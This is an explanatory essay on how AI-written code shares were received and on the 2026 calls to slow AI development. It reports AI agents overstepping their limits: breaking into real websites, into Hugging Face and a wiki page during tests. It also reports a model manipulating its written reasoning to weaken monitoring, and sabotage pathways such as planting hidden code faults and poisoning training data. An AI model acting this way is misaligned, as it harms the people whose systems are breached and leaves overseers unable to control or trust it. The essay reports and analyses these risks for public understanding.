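These thresholds are based on whether a model could do a researcher's job, how much it helps researchers, or how fast AI improves overall, not on the share of code that AI writes. In the August report that kept its automated research risk at "low", Anthropic also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code, according to Benzinga. Anthropic did not consider this enough to cross the threshold, which was correct under the policy's wording. AI could write all of a company's code without the company's models improving any faster than before.

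The sabotage threshold comes closest to covering AI-written code, because it depends partly on how heavily a company relies on its models. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a digest of the system card for Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic considered this danger applicable to that model and to some earlier ones. In August the company examined eight specific pathways, including planting hidden faults in code that would help a future misaligned model and poisoning such a model's training data. A model that writes most of the company's code has many chances to do either. The definition also requires some capacity for independent and deceptive action, so writing the code is not enough to meet it.

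The safeguard here is mostly disclosure, since Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk. In August it raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz doubts the monitoring is good enough. Models in one of Anthropic's own tests had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

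## Why AI-written code was received as a productivity gain

In October 2024 Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, and said this was "boosting productivity and efficiency" (Google, 2024). He gave the figure while discussing running the company "with speed and agility", just after mentioning the Gemini app team's move into DeepMind to streamline post-training. He did not connect AI coding with the building of Gemini.

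Reporters read the figure the same way. In Fortune, McKenna (2024) noted that some people accused technology companies of "blowing AI smoke" on earnings calls by praising their own spending without reporting any effect on productivity or savings. McKenna used the code share to show that Alphabet, Google's parent company, claimed progress on both productivity and savings. Silicon Republic's *A quarter of Google code now generated using AI* (2024) led with Pichai's view that the investment was paying off.

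The next big figure came in April 2025 at LlamaCon, a Meta conference, where Satya Nadella told Mark Zuckerberg that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories. Zuckerberg had no such number for Meta. Speaking of Llama, the company's family of language models, he bet that within a year "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI". GeekWire (2025) remarked that the headlines treated Nadella's number as the news. Crouse (2025), in *20% to 30% of Our Code Was Written by AI*, called it a "striking milestone", while SiliconANGLE's *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft’s code* (2025) added in its headline that "real change is still many years away". At least one reporter, Buntz (2025) in *Microsoft CEO says AI now writes up to 30% of company code*, put Zuckerberg's forecast in the headline next to Nadella's figure.

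Zuckerberg's remark was much closer to the old warnings than Nadella's, because it was about AI building AI. He was also guessing, and he said "I don't know" partway through.

By early 2026, Alphabet was citing the share of its code written by AI in answer to questions about costs. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how the company would find efficiencies to help pay for its data centres. The chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, replied that coding agents wrote about half of its code, which let engineers do more "with the current footprint". She then turned to agents that help to pay invoices. Computer Weekly read her reply as suggesting that Alphabet did not need more developers.

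In April 2026, Google announced at a conference for its cloud customers that 75 percent of its new code was AI-generated. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) lists the figure under "customer zero", the company's term for trying its technology on itself before selling it, along with faster marketing images for Chrome. Pichai also said that engineers were now "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) described this as perhaps more startling than the percentage, but drew a conclusion about jobs, citing a report that Snap had cut its planned hiring in the month its own figure reached 65 percent.

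Even in July, after Anthropic had published its own figures, Pichai presented agents as a way to deliver software sooner (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). He said a Chrome team was on course to finish two years' work in three months. He also announced that Google had started its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4, but did not say whether agents had helped to prepare it.

Fortune (2025) quotes a June 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman described researchers using AI to develop better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguished this from a system updating its own code completely autonomously, and presented it mainly as a reason to expect faster progress.

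### The same number in April and June

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread widely only in June 2026, after Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. That was barely above Google's 75 percent in April. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also said in April that models wrote or co-wrote a similar share of OpenAI's code.

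Three companies gave similar figures within a few months, but only Anthropic's set off a public argument about machines that build their successors. The most likely reason is that Anthropic described a trend that, "taken far enough", leads to an AI system developing its own successor, whereas Google described satisfied engineers.

The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic published evidence about research as well as code and makes little besides AI models, while most of Google's programmers presumably work on products such as Search, YouTube and Android. Still, if the size of the figure had caused the worry, April's figure should have been nearly as alarming as June's.

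### Gradual change and human review

One common explanation for the calm is that the change was gradual. AI's share of Google's new code was above 25 percent in October 2024. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a share of around 30 percent in 2025. The share was 50 percent that autumn and 75 percent the following April. Anyone who had accepted one of these figures had little reason to be shocked by the next.

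Investors and reporters already saw AI-written code as a productivity gain in October 2024, when Google announced its first figure. Gradual growth cannot explain that reaction, because there was no earlier figure to make the first one look ordinary. It probably helped the view last, partly because the percentage of code written by AI hid a change in how the work was done. A line that an engineer accepts from an autocompletion tool counts the same as one that an agent writes, runs and corrects by itself.

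People also stayed in charge, and Google mentioned this every time. Engineers "reviewed and accepted" the code in 2024, reviewed it in February 2026 and "approved" it in April. That would have satisfied the rule Altman proposed in 2015, which required a person to intervene in each round of self-improvement. Human review is a good reason for calm as long as the engineers actually check the code.

It is unclear from the announcements how closely anyone read the code. At LlamaCon, Nadella was already talking about agents for reviewing code, according to APH Networks' *Microsoft CEO claims 30% of its new code is written by AI*, and by mid-2026 Anthropic was using Claude to check changes that Claude had mostly written. The wording of the announcements hardly changed over those eighteen months, even as the reassurance they offered became weaker.

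### Code, research and the compiler

Another explanation is that writing code is only a small part of research, as many specialists believed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, often expecting the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the 25 thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce plenty of both.

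Seventeen of them nevertheless expected AI to progress from helping with programming to doing research. As one researcher at a leading company put it, a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). So even people who took the gap between code and research seriously still considered coding relevant. The gap is a better justification for the calm than an explanation of it, since early press coverage was mostly about spending and jobs, and the argument became prominent only in June 2026, when sceptics used it against Anthropic.

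AI-written code has been compared with the output of compilers, which nobody regards as a step towards machines taking over. A compiler is a program that translates code people can read into instructions a chip can run. When IBM's engineers introduced the Fortran language in 1957, they called it an "automatic coding system", because until then programmers had written much of what the compiler now produced. If a programmer writes 10 lines and the compiler turns them into 190 instructions, the machine has written 95 percent of the total.

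Compilers are even used to build their own successors. Programmers often write a compiler's next version in the language it translates, then compile it with the existing version. If the new version produces faster programs, it can then recompile its own source code to produce a faster copy of itself. Compiling the same source code a third time produces the same program, so any further gain depends on people thinking of another improvement.

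Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, also listed programming languages and "self-improvement" by machines as separate topics. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that almost any AI system depends on "some intelligence and a compiler optimization", so it would be hard to specify what a law against self-improvement prohibited.

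The comparison with compilers is a good argument against treating the share of code written by AI as a measure of danger, but it applies less well to agents. A compiler preserves the meaning of what a programmer wrote, including the mistakes, whereas an agent told to "find out why training keeps crashing" has to decide what to look at, what to change and when it has finished. In 2024, when most AI code still came as suggestions, an AI coding tool was in some ways a looser kind of compiler, but it is hard to describe the agents Pichai discussed in April 2026 that way.

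### Who published the figures and who was watching

The figures also came from companies that sell the tools. This best explains how the press framed them, since the companies presented the figures along with their own interpretation, to audiences that wanted to hear about returns. It also gave readers a reason to discount the figures. Semafor called the claims about time saved "pretty impossible to fact-check". When Anthropic made its more worrying claim, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in it too, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The analyst Michael Spencer pointed out that start-ups working on self-improvement were raising huge first rounds of funding.

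A motive to sell does not by itself lead a company to reassure the public, however. Anthropic sells one of the most popular coding agents and chose the alarming interpretation, which can also impress customers and investors. If the commercial explanation is right, the public will tend to hear whichever interpretation the seller prefers.

Most of the people one would have expected to object had set a different threshold for alarm. In May 2026 Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people might soon be able to build an AI that could produce its own successor. He thought recursive self-improvement would begin at that point and had not yet started. Altman also drew his line at complete autonomy, and hardly any of the early writers had made help with coding a condition for alarm. This explains the restraint of specialists who had thought about the matter for years, but not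 that of everybody else, who had never set a condition. One researcher at a frontier company complained to Field and colleagues about the "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement is not happening today but somebody will one day try it and succeed.

### What AI researchers were watching for

Field and colleagues did their interviews in August and September 2025, about midway between Google's first figure and Anthropic's June report. They spoke to seven researchers then working at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

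Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, most commonly because it would speed up all the other risks. Seventeen feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. While the press was reporting AI-written code as good news for shareholders, many researchers close to the subject were worried about where it might lead.

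The participants' view does not necessarily represent the whole field. The researchers invited 182 people, and anyone who found the subject silly had little reason to accept. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme. One author devised the themes alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the charts.

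When interviewers asked what would signal a rapid acceleration, participants mentioned skill at coding most often, in eight interviews. A professor at a Chinese university suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. The participants wanted to know what AI could do by itself, and none of the milestones the paper reports is a percentage of a company's code. Several of their tests can now be compared with events.

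| Milestone suggested in 2025 | Suggested by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete tasks that take a person 40 hours | Researcher at a leading company | Reached in about November, at a 50 percent success rate and on tasks with automatic scoring |
| AI trains a model with 7 billion weights almost unaided | Non-profit researcher | Partly reached; Sol ran Luna's post-training, adapting an existing configuration |
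| AI invents a new approach to post-training and shows that it works on a large model | PhD student | Not reached in Epoch AI's October experiment |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Non-profit researcher | Unclear; Anthropic's staff estimated twelvefold, but METR judged that progress had only doubled |
| Companies keep many of their most advanced systems internal | Forecaster | Some sign of it; Anthropic held back Model 2 |

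The researcher who proposed the 40-hour test thought reaching that threshold might take five more doublings of the time horizon, at about four months each, or until spring 2027. Models reached it in November 2026. Another frontier-company researcher named three milestones based on how well people could understand a model. At the first, people could not understand how the model worked at all. At the second, it no longer reasoned in readable steps, and at the third, it achieved things it could not explain to a person even if it tried its best.

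The participants agreed much less about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. They discussed candidates such as "autonomous self-improvement" and particular benchmark scores, but split over whether to have red lines at all, and even supporters saw problems with them. The main problem, according to the forecaster, is that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger behind it. For example, the share of code written by AI is easy to state as a number but only loosely connected to whether AI can improve itself.

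Others worried about enforcement, and one called verification "a nightmare". Some worried about timing, because a red line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless. A former frontier-company researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, which would have answered questions the earnings calls left open.

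The sharpest division was between the companies and the universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement, with encouragement from leadership. One PhD student said that raising such ideas in academia risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

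Company researchers attributed the disagreement to their having watched confident objections fail one after another, though some also noted that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. Sceptics attributed it to the companies' need to impress investors, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations are probably right, and the division may have contributed to the calm. The researchers best able to observe AI-written code worked for the companies publicising it, while the independent experts a journalist might have called were in a profession where expressing alarm could damage a reputation. Field and colleagues did not study press coverage, so this effect on the calm is only a plausible inference.

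### The case that the calm was right

The best defence of treating AI-written code as a productivity gain starts with John Thickstun's remark to ABC News that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. If such help were enough to start a runaway process, the process should have started by now. Thickstun also said that prominent researchers, including OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, had tried getting models to train and improve new ones. These attempts brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

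An alarm based on code share would also have gone off far too early. Copilot's share of its users' code had reached nearly 40 percent by June 2022, nine months before the release of GPT-4, which could manage only tasks of a few minutes. If governments had chosen 40 percent as their threshold, they would have mobilised in response to an autocompletion tool, and the next warning would have been harder to believe. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that the world may reach a chosen threshold and find that it is "not that big of a deal", after which the rule looks "pretty silly".

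Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to stay calm even if AI is powerful. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. The argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal".

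They also see "a growing chasm" between AI's stronger performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. Writing code that has to pass a set of tests is the first kind of task. The share of a company's code written by AI could therefore climb towards 100 percent while its models made little headway on research questions that nobody can score.

Kapoor and colleagues say they still take recursive self-improvement seriously, and they plan to repeat their open-ended tests on new models to get early warning of it. Their argument about slow organisations is weaker for AI companies. A hospital may take a decade to change how it works, but a laboratory that wants agents to do its research can reorganise in weeks. The Chinese professor in the interview study expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

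### The case that it was a missed warning

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, offers a counterargument to Thickstun. He told ABC News that the important thing is that the work speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI operates much faster than people. On this view, years of harmless assistance are weak evidence of what happens when AI does most of the work. He read Anthropic's charts as showing research coming "closer and closer to fully autonomous", and he called the attempt "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

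The coding figures were useful as a warning in 2024 because AI did not yet develop its successors without people, and a warning has to come before the thing it warns about. Between Google's first announcement and the autumn of 2026, AI went from suggesting lines of code to leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Anyone who had asked in 2024 where the figures were heading would have had nearly two years to prepare.

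The companies' positions shifted during that time, with little public discussion. A passage from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* (2024), quoted in *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement*, reports that Altman found it "really scary" to train an AI to make a better AI, and that OpenAI was not pursuing it. By the following summer he was writing about a larval version of recursive self-improvement, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced its research intern, though it said then that rapid self-improvement was not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Elon Musk sounded more eager when he said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in the development of xAI's Grok models.

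Aguirre's case is stronger for 2026 than for 2024. He was reacting to a measurement of research, which is much closer to what the early writers feared than the share of code written by AI. Even that measurement put none of Anthropic's work at the fully autonomous level, so "closer and closer" describes the direction of change but not how much further there is to go. He also leads an organisation that campaigns against building such systems, just as Pichai leads one that sells them.

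On the evidence of the time, it was reasonable not to be alarmed that AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code. It was less reasonable not to ask how much of the new code was used to train and test the next model, and who had decided what that code should do. In October 2024, and again in April 2026, Google gave the AI-written percentage for all its new code but not for the code behind Gemini.

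## Calls to slow AI development in 2026

A month after Google announced its 75 percent figure, Jack Clark looked at similar progress in *Automating AI Research* and put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. He said he held this view reluctantly and was not sure society was ready.

He did not expect it to happen in 2026. He thought that within a year or two somebody might demonstrate a model that trains its successor from start to finish, though probably only a small one, because leading models cost far more and depend on many more people.

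Clark began by arguing that AI could already do most or all of the engineering. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results. The best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. Agents were weaker at post-training small open models, where they scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions company researchers had made.

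He then argued that AI research needs few major insights. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. In between, researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it, so even an uncreative AI could advance the field, though more slowly. He admitted that there was little evidence of creativity in AI systems. Mathematicians who tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems got 13 solutions and thought one of them interesting. Epoch AI's October experiment, in which two models failed to match a recent human invention, later supported his doubts about creativity but did not test whether progress needs much of it.

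Clark's alarm therefore came from a forecast based on test scores. Coding was his first piece of evidence, but he cited what models could do, not how much of any company's code they wrote.

### Anthropic's case for an option to pause

In June, Clark and Marina Favaro put the share of code written by AI near the top of *When AI builds itself*. They warned of a later point in the same trend, when an AI system could design its own successor. Based on the evidence so far, Anthropic thought it more likely that AI would do most of the work while people kept choosing the directions and judging the results. It worried about both outcomes because either would leave little time to prepare.

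Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described this as urging "a global pause", although the article itself gives the conditions.

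A pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic compared this with arms control and thought it harder in one respect, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Chips and data also have many ordinary uses, and whoever kept going in secret could take the lead. Treaties such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles show that verification is possible, but the inspections and the trust behind them took decades to build.

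Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it proposed no answers. Its figure of more than 80 percent was therefore a reason to create a way to pause development, but the company did not suggest that this or any other percentage should trigger a pause.

Dario Amodei came closer to using code share as an alarm a few days later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that models that could hardly program four years earlier were now "writing most of the code" at the leading developers. He mentioned similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics, and complained that political institutions move too slowly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for four dangers, including automated research and development. He cited code share to argue for faster lawmaking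 and did not propose testing for it.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of Amodei, Clark and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development".

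The signatories said they were acting because leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, which might make AI abilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The Decoder points out that the signatories asked for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why they turned to a government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its promise to pause. The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

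The government had already restricted access to some models that year. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the launch of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use finished models, but the employees wanted a way to limit how fast companies developed new ones.

### September's warnings

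By September, the argument for slowing AI development included an incident from that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during security tests. In a letter published on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called models' recent behaviour a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, 2026). They asked the leading laboratories to coordinate the pace of development because they doubted that anything else could prevent a catastrophe.

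Two days later OpenAI published two posts. One announced the research intern and admitted that the company did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", as reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI also wrote that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", as quoted by ABC News. It kept its plan for an automated AI researcher.

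In the other post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave more specific reasons for slowing down. Companies check on their agents partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki warned that this was becoming less reliable. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing days earlier, could manipulate its written reasoning, and models could now do some complex tasks without writing out any reasoning. He also pointed to models' superhuman skill at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating.

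Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". But he also thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn considers that argument circular. Pachocki's two positions are compatible if a company builds only defensive systems it can monitor, but the company would then be judging its own monitoring.

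Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety. He named two things that had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

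When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could act for themselves and deceive, so researchers could learn something useful from an extra year or two of study.

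Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed within hours that development needed to slow. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counts nine hours from start to finish.

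### November's statement and the reasons compared

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement against Anthropic on 18 November, shortly before the company's shares began trading. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They evidently shared an objection to Anthropic's conduct rather than a wish to slow AI development.

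| Statement | Reason given | Part played by AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May | A forecast from tests of coding and research | Evidence of ability, with no company's code share |
| Anthropic, June | A trend towards AI that designs its successor | Prominent evidence for the trend |
| Amodei, June | The speed of AI progress in general | One example of that speed |
| Employees' letter, July | Companies close to automating AI research | None |
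| OpenAI and Pachocki, September | Weaker monitoring and growing cyber abilities, with no safe route to full self-improvement | Not among the stated dangers |
| Amodei, September | Faster progress from AI building AI, and the Hugging Face incident | Not named |
| Center for AI Safety, November | Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI and its dropped promise | Not part of the reported complaint |

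The share of code written by AI systems was most prominent in the debate in June, when nobody was yet asking for an immediate slowdown. By September, the heads of the largest companies were asking for one, but they cited the pace of research and agents that had attacked another company. One likely reason for the change is that further increases in code share added little to the argument once it had passed 80 percent, whereas the attack was new and easy to understand.

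### What the companies did

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after the Hugging Face incident, and it tightened internal security when early tests showed what Astra could do. It still released Astra within weeks of the incident and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Kahn also reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki page. In the same period, the company was asking for a law requiring developers to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

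Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the White House first dismissed the September call as a hoax. By the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei welcomed it as support for steps like his own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought the terms amounted to pressing ahead and letting the companies police themselves.

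Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, two months after its chief executive had called for a slower pace. Three weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January. He wanted the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said no security incident had caused the delay. He still considered a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

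The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Parekh, summarizing the essay, adds that dozens of technical staff had moved from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. The release pause was to last until Anthropic had better filters against misuse by users, so it protected the public but did little about AI systems writing code for their successors inside the company.

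Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's own wait could also get longer.

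The wait costs less time than it seems to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research g times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets the research back by

w × (1 − 1/g)

days. With a 14-day wait and a model that speeds up research by 20 percent, the loss is about 2.3 days. If the new model doubles the pace, it is 7 days, and with a 90-day wait it is 45. The rule therefore has little effect while each generation helps only a little more than the last, and a much larger one if self-improvement takes off. It also sets a minimum for what Toby Ord calls the generation time. With a 90-day wait, no more than about four successive generations a year could each contribute to the next, compared with 26 if the wait is 14 days.

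In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once full self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because of the older models. His objection is strong if the purpose is to solve alignment in the time gained. The wait is more useful as a test of whether a company can keep a model out of its own research, which companies would have to do under a longer legal wait.

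### The bills before Congress

Amodei wanted the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement, and thresholds that would block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh reports that the power to block would cover training inside a company as well as public releases. Most earlier rules took effect at release, too late to affect a model that was already helping to build the next one.

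Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
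| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by models, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and the employees asked for, because it could slow development itself. Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model to do research. Such a rule might not cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company kept for internal use.

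All of these measures are domestic, although the July letter asked for an international effort. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that starting with domestic measures may be sensible. The group, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", had earlier published a plan that began with international coordination, but thought that domestic measures might well come first in practice.

### Objections to the calls

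Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to its source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, so a slowdown would suit it, and that it was preparing to sell shares based on a claimed $30 trillion market. He concluded that the industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei was sincere.

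Trump's adviser David Sacks had earlier gone further and accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects this, and its November measures count somewhat against the charge because they delay only Anthropic. Its shares still rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced them, so investors did not seem to expect the delay to do much harm, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

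A company's evidence is also not false just because the company would benefit from a slowdown. METR, which does not sell AI models, estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Karpf's argument is stronger against letting Amodei set the terms of a slowdown than against slowing down.

The worry about rivals applies to countries too. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a law delayed them by 45 days per generation, as in the example above, four to eight generations would erase that lead unless Chinese developers slowed as well. He therefore wants tighter export controls on chips alongside the slowdown, but those controls may make an agreement with China harder to reach.

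Verification is the weakest part of every proposal. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company that admits them is keeping a new model out of its capability research, but they could not find a secret training run elsewhere. Even when METR had close access to Anthropic, the public received a heavily redacted report. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, because better training code or a more reliable agent can serve both equally well. A company that wanted to evade the 14-day rule could describe much of its work as safety research.

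### The November forecasts

On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its AI forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every forecaster judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

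Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. METR had published its own rough estimate for Anthropic five days earlier. A forecast based on such an uncertain figure should change a lot when the figure is revised. Faster research also does not show that AI is about to replace the researchers, because the same speed-up could come from people running many more experiments. The evidence is still more directly relevant than the benchmarks Clark used in May, because it concerns AI's effect on the pace of research inside a company.

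Clark predicted research with no people involved, while the AI Futures Project predicted AI that could replace the best researchers. A company might have such AI for some time before it let its researchers go. Both forecast dates are early by the standards of lawmaking. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it on the first day of 2027, they would take effect in July 2028.
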